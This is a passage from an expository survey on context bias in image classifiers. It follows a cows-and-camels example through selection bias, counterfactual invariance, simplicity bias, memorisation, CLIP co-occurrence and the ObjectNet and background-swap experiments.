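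For example, suppose a photograph's chance of inclusion depends only on whether it was taken at a tourist site. Tourist sites account for 80 percent of the sand photographs in the dataset but only 20 percent of the sand sightings in the world. Cows make up 2 percent of the sand photographs at tourist sites and 40 percent elsewhere. Cows' raw share of the sand photographs is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 percent. The corrected share is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 40 = 32.4 percent. This correction assumes that nothing else affects inclusion. If photographers elsewhere also preferred camels on sand, 32.4 percent would be too low.

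Bareinboim and colleagues extend the idea to causal effects. If a set of variables $Z$ meets conditions that deal with both confounding and selection, then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z, S=1)\, P(z).$$

In the simplest case, where the cause $X$ doesn't affect $Z$, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is recoverable if $Z$ blocks every backdoor path from $X$ to $Y$ and inclusion in the dataset is independent of $Y$ given $X$ and $Z$. The dataset must also record $Z$, and the distribution of $Z$ in the whole population must be known. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) still uses this notion of recoverability and focuses on problems that need unbiased external data.

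Recording the step through which a variable affects inclusion is sometimes enough to correct selection bias. Bareinboim and Pearl give the example of oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, and researchers suspected that bleeding led women to see their doctors, which would overrepresent oestrogen users and make the estimated effect too high. Comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the correct odds ratio, if the causal diagram is right. Similarly, if the ground in a photograph affected inclusion only through the caption, an analyst who kept the captions could compare images whose captions treat the ground the same way. Most image datasets keep no record of the scenes that failed at each stage, so this correction depends on somebody having planned for it.

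Without outside data, an analyst can still ask how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion. Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, tried this on a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 adults, for which they had estimates from both the full sample and the selected one. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a bowel examination was 0.76 among the 88 percent who agreed to have their records linked, and 0.69 among everyone. The bias was small, but the selected sample left out only one person in eight, whereas the balanced world leaves out nine sightings in ten. If matching scenes were between two and ten times as likely to be included as mismatched ones, selection would account for a factor between 4 and 100, and the odds ratio in the world would be between 3.6 and 90, a wide range that still rules out independence because it excludes 1.

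With enough outside information about each scene's chance of inclusion, an analyst can also weight the photographs to undo the selection.

### Whether the label causes the image

The diagrams so far have left out the image. We could draw an arrow from label to image, because a cow in front of the camera causes cow-coloured pixels. Predicting the label from the image is then anticausal prediction, which means predicting a cause from its effect. We could also draw the arrow from image to label, because an annotator looks at the pixels and types "cow". The same task is then causal prediction, since the label is an effect of the image.

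Arjovsky and colleagues present the disagreement as a conversation between two fictional students. One has heard the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf argue that recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, since the writer has a digit in mind before making the marks. The other replies that most image classification is causal, because the model has to imitate people who annotate what they see. If annotators are consistent, $P(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$ should be the same in every collection, and ordinary training has a good chance of success. The students agree that in some cases the label doesn't come from the image, such as when an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy.

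Context bias remains a problem under the causal view. Careful annotators would label a cow on a beach correctly in any collection, so the probability of the label given the full image is the same across collections. But a model trained on 25 such photographs may still not learn that probability.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents a third view, in which hidden variables cause both image and label. It also cites evidence for the anticausal view from semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled images and many unlabelled ones. If the label causes the image, the distribution of images contains information about the labels, so unlabelled images should help, and in many experiments they do.

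For photographs, the dispute is partly about which label we mean. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) puts two labels in one diagram: the true class, which causes the image, and the recorded class, which an annotator derives from it. Chaibub Neto also separates the process in the world from the process in the annotator's head, and models only the first. If the annotator is always right, the two labels are identical and the choice between them matters little, but they can differ when the image is unclear. An annotator who sees a brown smudge on a distant meadow may write "cow" because of the meadow, in which case the background has affected the recorded label. But an uploader who stood in the meadow knew what the animal was without looking at the photo, so a label taken from the uploader's caption can be anticausal even though a person wrote it.

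### When predictions should be independent of context

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed that the direction of the arrow affects how we should test a model. Let $Z$ be the context feature, here the ground, and let $X(z)$ be the image we would have had if the ground had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

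$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

In other words, replacing the grass under a given animal with sand never changes the prediction.

They divide the image into three parts by cause and effect, without needing to say which pixels belong to which.

| Part of the image | Symbol | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected by the context | $X_Z^{\perp}$ | Horns or a hump |
| No causal link with the label | $X_Y^{\perp}$ | The turf |
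| Causal links with both | $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ | The pose of a grazing animal |

In both of their diagrams, the context has arrows into the second and third parts. In the anticausal diagram, the label has arrows into the first and third parts. In the causal diagram, those two arrows are reversed, so the first and third parts cause the label. Both diagrams also have a dashed line between label and context, which stands for confounding, selection or both. A model learns to use the turf because of the association this line represents.

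A counterfactually invariant model can use only $X_Z^{\perp}$. Since nobody can observe the same scene on two kinds of ground, Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences that show up in ordinary data. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the following conditions, which every counterfactually invariant model must satisfy:

| Direction | Source of the dashed line | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes image | Confounding, selection or both | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z \mid Y$ |
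| Image causes label | Confounding only | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z$ |
| Image causes label | Selection only, and the association is "purely spurious" | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z \mid Y$ |

The proof follows the paths from $X_Z^{\perp}$ to $Z$. In the anticausal diagram, the only path from the horns to the ground goes through the animal, so horns and ground are independent among cows and among camels.

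When the image causes the label and there is only confounding, the label is a collider. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review gets from its text, without relying on whether the review is positive. Book reviewers may be more positive than clothing reviewers, and people who buy books may also vote "helpful" more often. Across all reviews, writing quality is independent of tone. But among reviews with many votes, a negative one is less likely to be about a book, so it probably got its votes because it is well written. Holding the label fixed therefore creates a link between writing quality and tone, which is why the second condition leaves the label out.

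When the causal diagram includes selection, the data are already conditioned on a consequence of the label, and this conditioning links the text's quality to its tone. Holding the label fixed breaks the link but could open another path through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, which the "purely spurious" requirement excludes. The theorem has no condition for data where the image causes the label and both confounding and selection are present, though many web collections with human annotations probably fit that description.

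The two conditions can conflict badly. A perfect model that identifies every animal in the running example by its anatomy predicts "cow" for all cows and no camels on either ground, so its predictions are independent of the ground given the label. But it predicts "cow" for 95 percent of the grass photographs and 5 percent of the sand photographs, so its predictions are far from independent of the ground overall. Any model required to predict "cow" for the same share of photographs on both grounds would make at least 450 mistakes on the 1,000 photographs, for an accuracy of at most 55 percent.

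The second condition doesn't apply here, even when an annotator wrote the labels and regions caused the confounding, because its causal diagram assumes that the part of the image unaffected by context is statistically independent of the context. In photographs from two regions, horns and grass occur together because the region influences both, so a model that uses only horns would fail the test. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work. For object photographs, comparing predictions within each true class usually makes more sense.

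The same limitation can affect the anticausal diagram. Hardy breeds of cattle may be more common on dry ground. A model could recognise these breeds with less confidence, for reasons unrelated to sand, so its predictions for cows would differ between grass and sand. Forcing the predictions to match would throw away useful information about breed.

A model can also pass the test without being counterfactually invariant, because the test's conditions apply to groups of images, while invariance must hold for each image. For example, if half the cows on each ground are black and half are brown, a model that misses black cows on grass and brown cows on sand still recognises half the cows on each ground. Among cows, its predictions are therefore independent of the ground, but changing the ground would change its answer for every cow.

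Several invariance methods add a training penalty to enforce one of these conditions, and enforcing the wrong one can do harm. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments on anticausal text data, penalising dependence without regard to the label made the model *more* sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

### How much of the association is spurious

Cows live on grass more than camels do, so it is reasonable to use the ground to help identify an animal in fog. Suppose the visible shape is four times as likely for a camel as for a cow, and the ground is grass. In the balanced world, where the whole association comes from selection, the probability that the animal is a cow is 20 percent. In the world with two equally common regions, the grass alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for a cow, and the shape lowers the probability to 83 percent. If the odds ratio of 361 is half real in the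 sense above, 19 from the world and 19 from selection, and the animals and grounds are equally common, the probability is about 52 percent. In all three cases, the 1,000 photographs would support an answer of 83 percent from a model trained on them.

In the two-region world, the ground helps predict the animal only because it is a clue to the region. An observer who already knows the region learns nothing more about the animal from the ground. The association between ground and animal holds among all sightings, not just among photographs. But the ground has no effect on the animal, and the association will change if the mix of regions changes.

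Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide whether a given dependence is spurious, but they define one special case. The association between $Y$ and $Z$ is purely spurious if

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z.$$

Once we know the ground and the parts of the image that the ground doesn't affect, the rest of the image gives no further information about the animal. The name is a little misleading, because the two-region world can satisfy this definition even though its association is real and helps identify animals in fog. The definition excludes evidence produced jointly by the label and the context.

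Suppose, for example, that only cows graze with their heads down, and only on grass. A lowered head then proves that the animal is a cow, in every region and under every selection rule. A counterfactually invariant model still has to ignore the pose, because it would be different if the ground were sand. Veitch and colleagues prove that, in general, invariance can therefore make predictions worse than they need to be. But the best invariant model has the smallest worst-case loss if the association is purely spurious, every ground in the data occurs with more than one animal, and the paper's other conditions hold. The worst case covers all distributions with the same causal relations and the same share of each label, whatever the confounding or selection. A user who expects the camera to stay in the same two regions doesn't face that worst case and may reasonably prefer a model that uses the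 grass.

Most machine learning papers do not define "spurious" causally. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and recorded the reason or reasons each gave for objecting to a correlation.

| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44 |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36 |
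| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28 |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18 |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4 |

The 4 percent may be a somewhat low estimate of causal thinking in the field, because Bell and Wang searched for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and a paper about selection bias might use none of these terms. Still, the objections differ, and they can lead to different judgments about using grass to recognize cows. Grass isn't relevant, because it isn't part of a cow, but using it is arguably human-like, since people use surroundings to identify distant animals. It seems harmless in a holiday photo app, but less so in a system that counts livestock for drought relief and misses cattle on bare ground.

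Bell and Wang also show that a correlation can be dependable without being causal. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, but a model could predict the tides fairly well from moonlight as long as the moon stays in its orbit. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what developers or users expect of the model.

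This seems right about the verdict, but it understates how much of the question is factual. Nobody's expectations affect whether selection contributed a factor of 4 or 361 to the odds ratio, or how the association varies between regions. The user has to specify where the model will work, which Bell and Wang found that papers appealing to generalisation rarely do. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so "does not generalise" means little without that information. The grass is a useless cue but does little harm if the model runs on a fixed camera at a farm in region A, while the same 1,000 photographs are a poor guide to what the ground implies about the animal if travellers use the model in an app on any animal they meet.

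## How training turns co-occurrence into predictions

A model that uses only the ground is right on 95 percent of the 1,000 photographs, but on only half of the sightings in the balanced world, where animal and ground are independent. Ordinary training measures loss only on the photographs, so accuracy in the balanced world has no influence on the resulting model.

### The best predictor for the dataset uses the grass

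As with the animal in fog, grass can outweigh a blurred shape. Suppose the shape is nine times as likely for a camel as for a cow. If shape and ground are independent within each kind of animal, we can combine this ratio with the odds of 19 to 1 for a cow on grass:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})} = 19 \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 2.1, \qquad P(\text{cow}) = \frac{19}{19+9} \approx 0.68.$$

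The best answer is "cow", even though the shape suggests a camel. If nine-tenths of the camels and a tenth of the cows have this camel-like shape, then on average 22.5 camels and 47.5 cows on grass have it. Cows therefore make up 68 percent of the 70 animals on grass with this shape.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for an image whose correct label received probability $p$. The table compares three predictors, each of which gives the best probabilities for the dataset based on the evidence it uses. Shape is either cow-like or camel-like, and it matches the correct label 90 percent of the time.

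| Evidence used | Accuracy on the dataset (%) | Loss on the dataset | Accuracy if independent (%) | Loss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90 | 0.33 | 90 | 0.33 |
| Ground | 95 | 0.20 | 50 | 1.52 |
| Both | 95 | 0.12 | 50 | 0.79 |

Training favours the last row because it has the lowest loss on the dataset, and a random held-out set would favour it too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, where relying on a spurious feature can lower test loss on data from the same source.

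This explains why a network misclassifies blurred animals, but not why it misclassifies clearly visible ones. If the shape were 1,000 times as likely for a camel as for a cow, the probability that the animal on grass is a cow would fall to 19/1,019, or about 2 percent. The best predictor therefore recognises a clear camel on any ground. To explain failures on clear images, we have to look at how networks learn.

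### Simple features and easy features

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the labels as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is high for one label and low for the other, but four if the labels alternate in five bands along the feature.

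"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and many complex ones, whose values alternate between classes in bands. Each feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features together had almost no effect. In a second test, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck, and the networks again used the simpler feature, the digit, and ignored the vehicle.

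In another version, Shah and colleagues added noise that limited the simple feature to 95 percent accuracy, while the banded features still allowed 100 percent. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. This matches the running example, where the ground gives 95 percent accuracy and a careful look at the animal could give nearly 100 percent.

Networks trained on photographs are rarely so extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) report worst-group accuracies of 66.4 and 72.6 percent for ordinary training on Waterbirds, depending on how they chose the final model. Such a network must use the bird, though less than it should, because a model that ignored the bird would misclassify almost all the waterbirds on land.

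A feature can also be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the image. They generated data with two features and compared how much trained networks relied on each with how much an optimal classifier would. When the less reliable feature had a much larger amplitude, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. A standard image network showed the same bias on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square when the less reliable shape was four times as large. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, so this bias could explain part of their influence.

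Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99 percent predictive of the label while varying how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images.

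They also derived a formula for wide two-layer networks. Let $a_i$ be the amplitude of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ measure how far apart the two labels lie on that feature. A larger $\mu_i$ means a more predictive feature. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. If the ground is 95 percent predictive ($\mu = 1.64$) and the animal is 99 percent predictive ($\mu = 2.33$), the ground would have more influence once its amplitude was about 1.4 times the animal's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this exact threshold is unlikely to hold for a real network.

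Easy features also have a head start. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, showed it the birds and the backgrounds separately. Its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds. They proved that, in a simplified model of training, the spurious feature dominates at first if

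$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature and $\alpha$ is the share of matching images. For the cows and camels, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the ground needs to be only 11 percent stronger than the animal. With equal numbers of matching and mismatched images, the left side is zero and the condition can't hold.

Availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the label. In a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut added, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and the other more slowly. Measuring early learning speed can therefore miss a context feature that affects the finished model.

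### Memorising the exceptions

The head start matters partly because the mismatched images may not force the network to correct itself later. After the network has learned to use the ground, the 50 images of cows on sand or camels on grass still produce a large loss. The network can reduce this loss by learning to recognise the animals or by memorising the 50 images from details that occur nowhere else, such as a particular fence post.

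In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that large networks tend towards whichever solution needs less memorising. In the running example, relying on the ground leaves 50 exceptions to memorise, while relying on a shape clue that is right 90 percent of the time leaves 100, so a large network would tend to use the ground.

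Their proof concerns linear models with many noise features, which stand for the details peculiar to each image. When there are enough of these features, the model can fit one image without affecting its predictions on any other, but each image it memorises makes its weights larger. Training converges to the smallest weights $w$ that separate the labels with a fixed margin. For $n$ images, of which $n_{\text{min}}$ are mismatched,

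$$\lVert w_{\text{ground}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{shape}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise and the $\gamma$s are constants. The first bound grows with the number of mismatched images and the second with the number of all images, because a noisy shape clue leaves exceptions in every group. If mismatched images are rare enough, the model that uses the ground has smaller weights. The full theorem requires at least 2,000 matching images for each mismatched one, a far more lopsided dataset than Waterbirds or the cows and camels.

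The experiments used a training loss that gave every group the same total weight. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blonde hair is correlated with being female, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 percent. The largest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had an error of 26.6 percent, while every model large enough to fit all the training images had an error of at least 42.4 percent. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, larger models no longer did worse when Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups or removed the information in the spurious feature.

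This result depends on the equal group weights, so it doesn't show that large models are more prone to context bias in general. A small model can't memorise the heavily weighted mismatched images, so it has to find a pattern that fits them. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training more widely and found that larger models did no worse on the hardest group. When models were first trained on another dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds, where a 152-layer network had about 18 percent less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Size made little difference on CelebA, and models trained from scratch did not improve with size on any of the datasets.

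Bayat and colleagues show how memorisation can do harm under ordinary training. They simulated images of cows and camels, 90 percent of which paired the animal with its usual background. The animal feature fully determined the label, but the background feature was easier to learn. When the images had no individual details, the model learned the background first, then shifted to the animal to fit the exceptions, and became accurate on both matching and mismatched test images. When they added details unique to each image, the model memorised the exceptions instead. Its training loss fell to zero, which left nothing to push it towards the animal, and it failed on new mismatched images. Memorisation can therefore cause trouble even when the core feature isn't noisy, as long as the network learns that feature slowly.

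There is some evidence that real networks do this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons, which would explain why accuracy is high on mismatched training images but not on similar test images.

Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, whereas the linear models in Sagawa's and Bayat's studies relied heavily on the spurious feature. These results are compatible because Hermann's data contained only the two features, so a model had no others it could use to memorise examples. Ease of learning and memorisation are separate mechanisms, and both can operate when models train on real photographs.

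### Centred objects and one-pixel shifts

Framing is a context feature that most photographs share. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) examined it in ImageNet by marking the dogs' eyes in the "Tibetan terrier" category. Almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face. They also ran statistical tests across the other categories and found that objects had typical positions and sizes.

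Azulay and Weiss then tested whether this affected what networks learned. Training had included random crops of each photograph, which should have taught the networks that small shifts don't matter. They shifted each of 1,000 test images by one pixel, a change people can't see, and recorded whether the predicted label changed. They rated an image as typical if it closely resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, as measured by another network. The label almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical.

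A network can reach zero training error by learning to ignore shifts only in centred close-ups. But atypical images may also be harder to classify, and a tiny change can alter an uncertain prediction. In a more direct test, Azulay and Weiss shrank images and placed them inside a larger frame. A one-pixel change altered about 10 percent of predictions when the pictures were close to the networks' input size, and about 30 percent when they were less than half that size. But shrinking also removes detail, so this test doesn't fully separate unfamiliar framing from difficulty.

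Photographers' habits are one reason that shifting an image can change a network's prediction, and the network's design is another. Many networks process an image on coarser and coarser grids, and a one-pixel shift changes which points fall on the grid. Blurring the signal before each reduction in resolution helped, but a shift still changed up to 20 percent of predictions on atypical images.

Newer networks give much steadier labels. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that a random one-pixel shift changed the label 2.4 percent of the time for DINOv2 and 5.6 percent for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The networks' internal representations were less stable: in about 40 percent of images, some one-pixel shift changed which other photograph had the most similar representation. Shifman and Weiss did not separate typical from atypical images, so their figures don't show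 whether framing still accounts for the remaining errors.

Position and size matter more when the background is also unusual. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) report in *Corner Cases* that the box around an ImageNet object fills about half of the image on average. They cut out these boxes, filled the holes with an image-editing model, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best network they tested, which scored 85.9 percent on the unedited images.

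| Object's share of the image | Own background, centre (%) | Own background, corner (%) | Random background, centre (%) | Random background, corner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| About one seventh | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| One sixteenth | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |

A random background lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points when a centred object fills a quarter of the image, and by 39 points when it fills a sixteenth. Photographs in which the animal fills the frame therefore hide some of a model's reliance on context, since the same model does much worse on a distant animal in an unexpected place.

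Some of this reliance is reasonable. A small object gives weaker evidence about its shape, so even the best predictor would give more weight to the background. The pasted boxes also looked artificial, and a random background could contain another object that the network recognised. In a separate comparison across ImageNet categories, Fatima and colleagues removed the objects and checked how often the network still identified the category. It did so slightly more often in categories whose objects tend to be small or off-centre, which supports the link between framing and context only weakly.

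### Unusual pairs in CLIP

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which might seem enough to cover unusual combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether its accuracy still depends on how often two things appear together. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair:

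$$\text{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}.$$

PMI is zero if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. In the running example, cow and grass have a PMI of ln(0.475/0.25) = 0.64, while cow and sand have a PMI of ln(0.025/0.25) = −2.30. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies matters because CLIP does worse on rare objects, and rare pairs often contain rare objects.

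Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet category and a companion, such as an object that might appear beside it. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator drew the scene. CLIP then had to name the ImageNet category. Its accuracy rose almost linearly with the pair's PMI (r = 0.97), and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5 percent of images with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest. The correlation must describe groups of images with similar PMI, since accuracy is an average over many images. Single predictions are much harder to forecast.

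The image generator also learned from existing images, so it may draw unusual pairs badly, in which case CLIP would do worse on them even if it had no context bias. To address this, Qu and Xie edited real ImageNet photographs by pasting in a small generated picture of a companion, at most a tenth of the size of the original. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap to 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited images nearly closed the gap on other edited images but hardly helped on the fully generated ones.

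Larger models did only slightly better. On the generated images, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest. All four were trained on LAION-400M, so this is weak evidence about models trained on more or better-balanced data.

The pattern also carried over to LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's image codes to a language model. Qu and Xie trained a version with the LAION-400M CLIP and averaged the PMI of the words in each question and answer. The gap was 15 points both on questions about text in images (r = 0.70) and on open-ended questions about everyday photographs (r = 0.62). When the correct answer was "yes", LLaVA was more likely to give it if the question's words often occurred together.

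A few months earlier, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached the more optimistic conclusion that CLIP learns to recognise objects independently of what appears with them. They selected photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in a model's training data, although each object did. CLIP matched these photographs with their captions almost as well as it matched photographs with familiar combinations. How often each individual object occurred in the training data predicted CLIP's success.

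The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure co-occurrence differently and test CLIP on different tasks. A combination can be missing from a dataset because its objects are rare. If two objects each appear in one of every 100,000 captions, we would expect only 0.04 captions in 400 million to name both by chance, so the absence of such a caption doesn't show that the objects appear together less often than chance predicts. PMI, by contrast, compares a pair's frequency with what chance predicts. In the study by Wiedemer and colleagues, a caption that named both objects gave CLIP two ways to find the right photograph, and a match anywhere in the top ten counted as a success. Qu and Xie required the correct category as the first choice, with a second object present that could interfere with the prediction. CLIP may well recognise an object in a new combination and still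 lose some accuracy when the combination is unlikely.

These correlations do not prove that co-occurrence in the training data caused the errors. Qu and Xie changed the test images but not the captions CLIP had learned from, and pairs with low PMI could be difficult for other reasons. For example, an out-of-place object might stand out more and distract a model whatever its training data. LLaVA with OpenAI's original CLIP showed much the same correlation, even though Qu and Xie calculated PMI from a different dataset, LAION-400M. They infer that web collections share the same common and rare pairs, which is plausible, but pairs that are hard for any model would produce the same result. Captions are also an imperfect record of what an image shows, because people don't mention everything in it (human reporting bias).

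The pasting experiment shows that adding an object can change CLIP's prediction about the rest of the photograph. To show that the training data causes this effect, researchers would have to train identical CLIP models on collections that differ only in how often certain pairs occur. The Waterbirds experiment by Hermann and colleagues was a small-scale version of this test.

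## Detecting which context features a model relies on

A context feature can predict the label in a dataset without the model using it. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reports an experiment on Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset, in which a network was trained only on a 20 × 20 pixel square from a blank corner of each photograph. The network identified the right person 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.57 percent for guessing. The corners must carry some trace of each person's session, perhaps its lighting, but a network given the whole face might still ignore them. Similarly, dataset classification can show that two collections differ, but not what a model has learned from either.

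The 1,000 photographs of cows and camels are likewise the same whether the model trained on them goes by the ground or by the animal. To find out which it uses, we have to change the ground under an animal and see whether the answer changes. If $X(z)$ is the image a cow would have given on ground $z$, the average effect among cows is

$$\Delta = P\big(f(X(\text{grass})) = \text{cow}\big) - P\big(f(X(\text{sand})) = \text{cow}\big).$$

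Comparing accuracy on the existing photographs doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Suppose a model recognises 98 percent of the 475 cows on grass and 15 of the 25 on sand, a difference of 38 points. The cows on sand may stand farther from the camera or in harsher light, and with only 25 photographs the margin of error is about 19 points either way. Editing the photographs to show all 500 cows on both grounds would solve both problems, if nothing else changed. Another option is to assign real objects to real backgrounds at random, so that the objects on each background are alike on average.

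### Household objects in randomly chosen rooms

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set of 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, by paying crowdsourcing workers to take pictures at home. They randomly assigned each job one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so chance decided whether a worker photographed a kettle in the kitchen or the bedroom. The worker's phone showed a box for lining up the object in the required position, but no example photograph.

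Six networks trained on ImageNet, all released between 2012 and 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 categories. Seven people averaged about 95 percent in a preliminary test.

This drop is the main result, but it does not come from the randomised part of the experiment. ObjectNet and ImageNet also differ in their cameras, lighting and individual objects. Barbu and colleagues argue that the randomised settings cause the difficulty. As evidence, they retrained the last layer of a 152-layer network on eight ObjectNet photographs per category. Its accuracy rose from 29 to 39 percent, whereas similar training on 11 other datasets had raised accuracy by about 37 points. If the only problem were how phone pictures look, a few examples should have helped more. But more varied objects in ObjectNet could also explain the small gain.

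The randomised comparison is between settings within ObjectNet. For the same network, accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings within each category before averaging, so the best room could be the kitchen for kettles and the bedroom for pillows. This makes sense if context bias depends on the pairing of object and room, but it also means that chance differences produce a gap. A category has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the network were right 29 percent of the time in every room, chance alone would separate the best and worst of the four rooms by about 15 points on average, or a little less because categories differ in difficulty. The 15-point gap for rooms is therefore weak evidence that background has any effect. Ranking the rooms on half of the photographs and measuring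 the gap on the other half would solve this problem.

Randomisation also left much uncontrolled. Workers chose where in the room to put the object and how much clutter to leave around it. Some held the object and others propped it up. Barbu and colleagues then discarded about 48 percent of the 95,824 photographs they received, mostly because workers had photographed a screen or worked from a shared site where many people used the same backgrounds. Discarding photographs can reintroduce selection into a randomised experiment. If workers gave up more often on awkward assignments, such as an upside-down lamp in a washroom, the surviving photographs of lamps in washrooms would be unusually easy ones. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that rotation remained correlated with object type, since some objects are hard to turn.

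### Moving objects between photographs

In principle, editing changes only an object's surroundings and keeps the object the same. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad categories, such as dogs, insects and fish, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. To remove a background's original object, they cut out the rectangle containing it and filled the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the photograph. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, after two kinds of training.

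| Test images | Trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories (%) | Trained on the nine categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on another background from its own category | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a random background | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background without object | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The first network loses 20 points when objects are moved to random backgrounds, and 14 points even when the new backgrounds come from the objects' own categories. Much of that 14-point loss probably comes from cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Xiao and colleagues therefore count only the difference between the second and third rows, which they call the background gap. It is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks they tested, it ranged from about 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and from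 about 13 to 22 after training on the nine categories.

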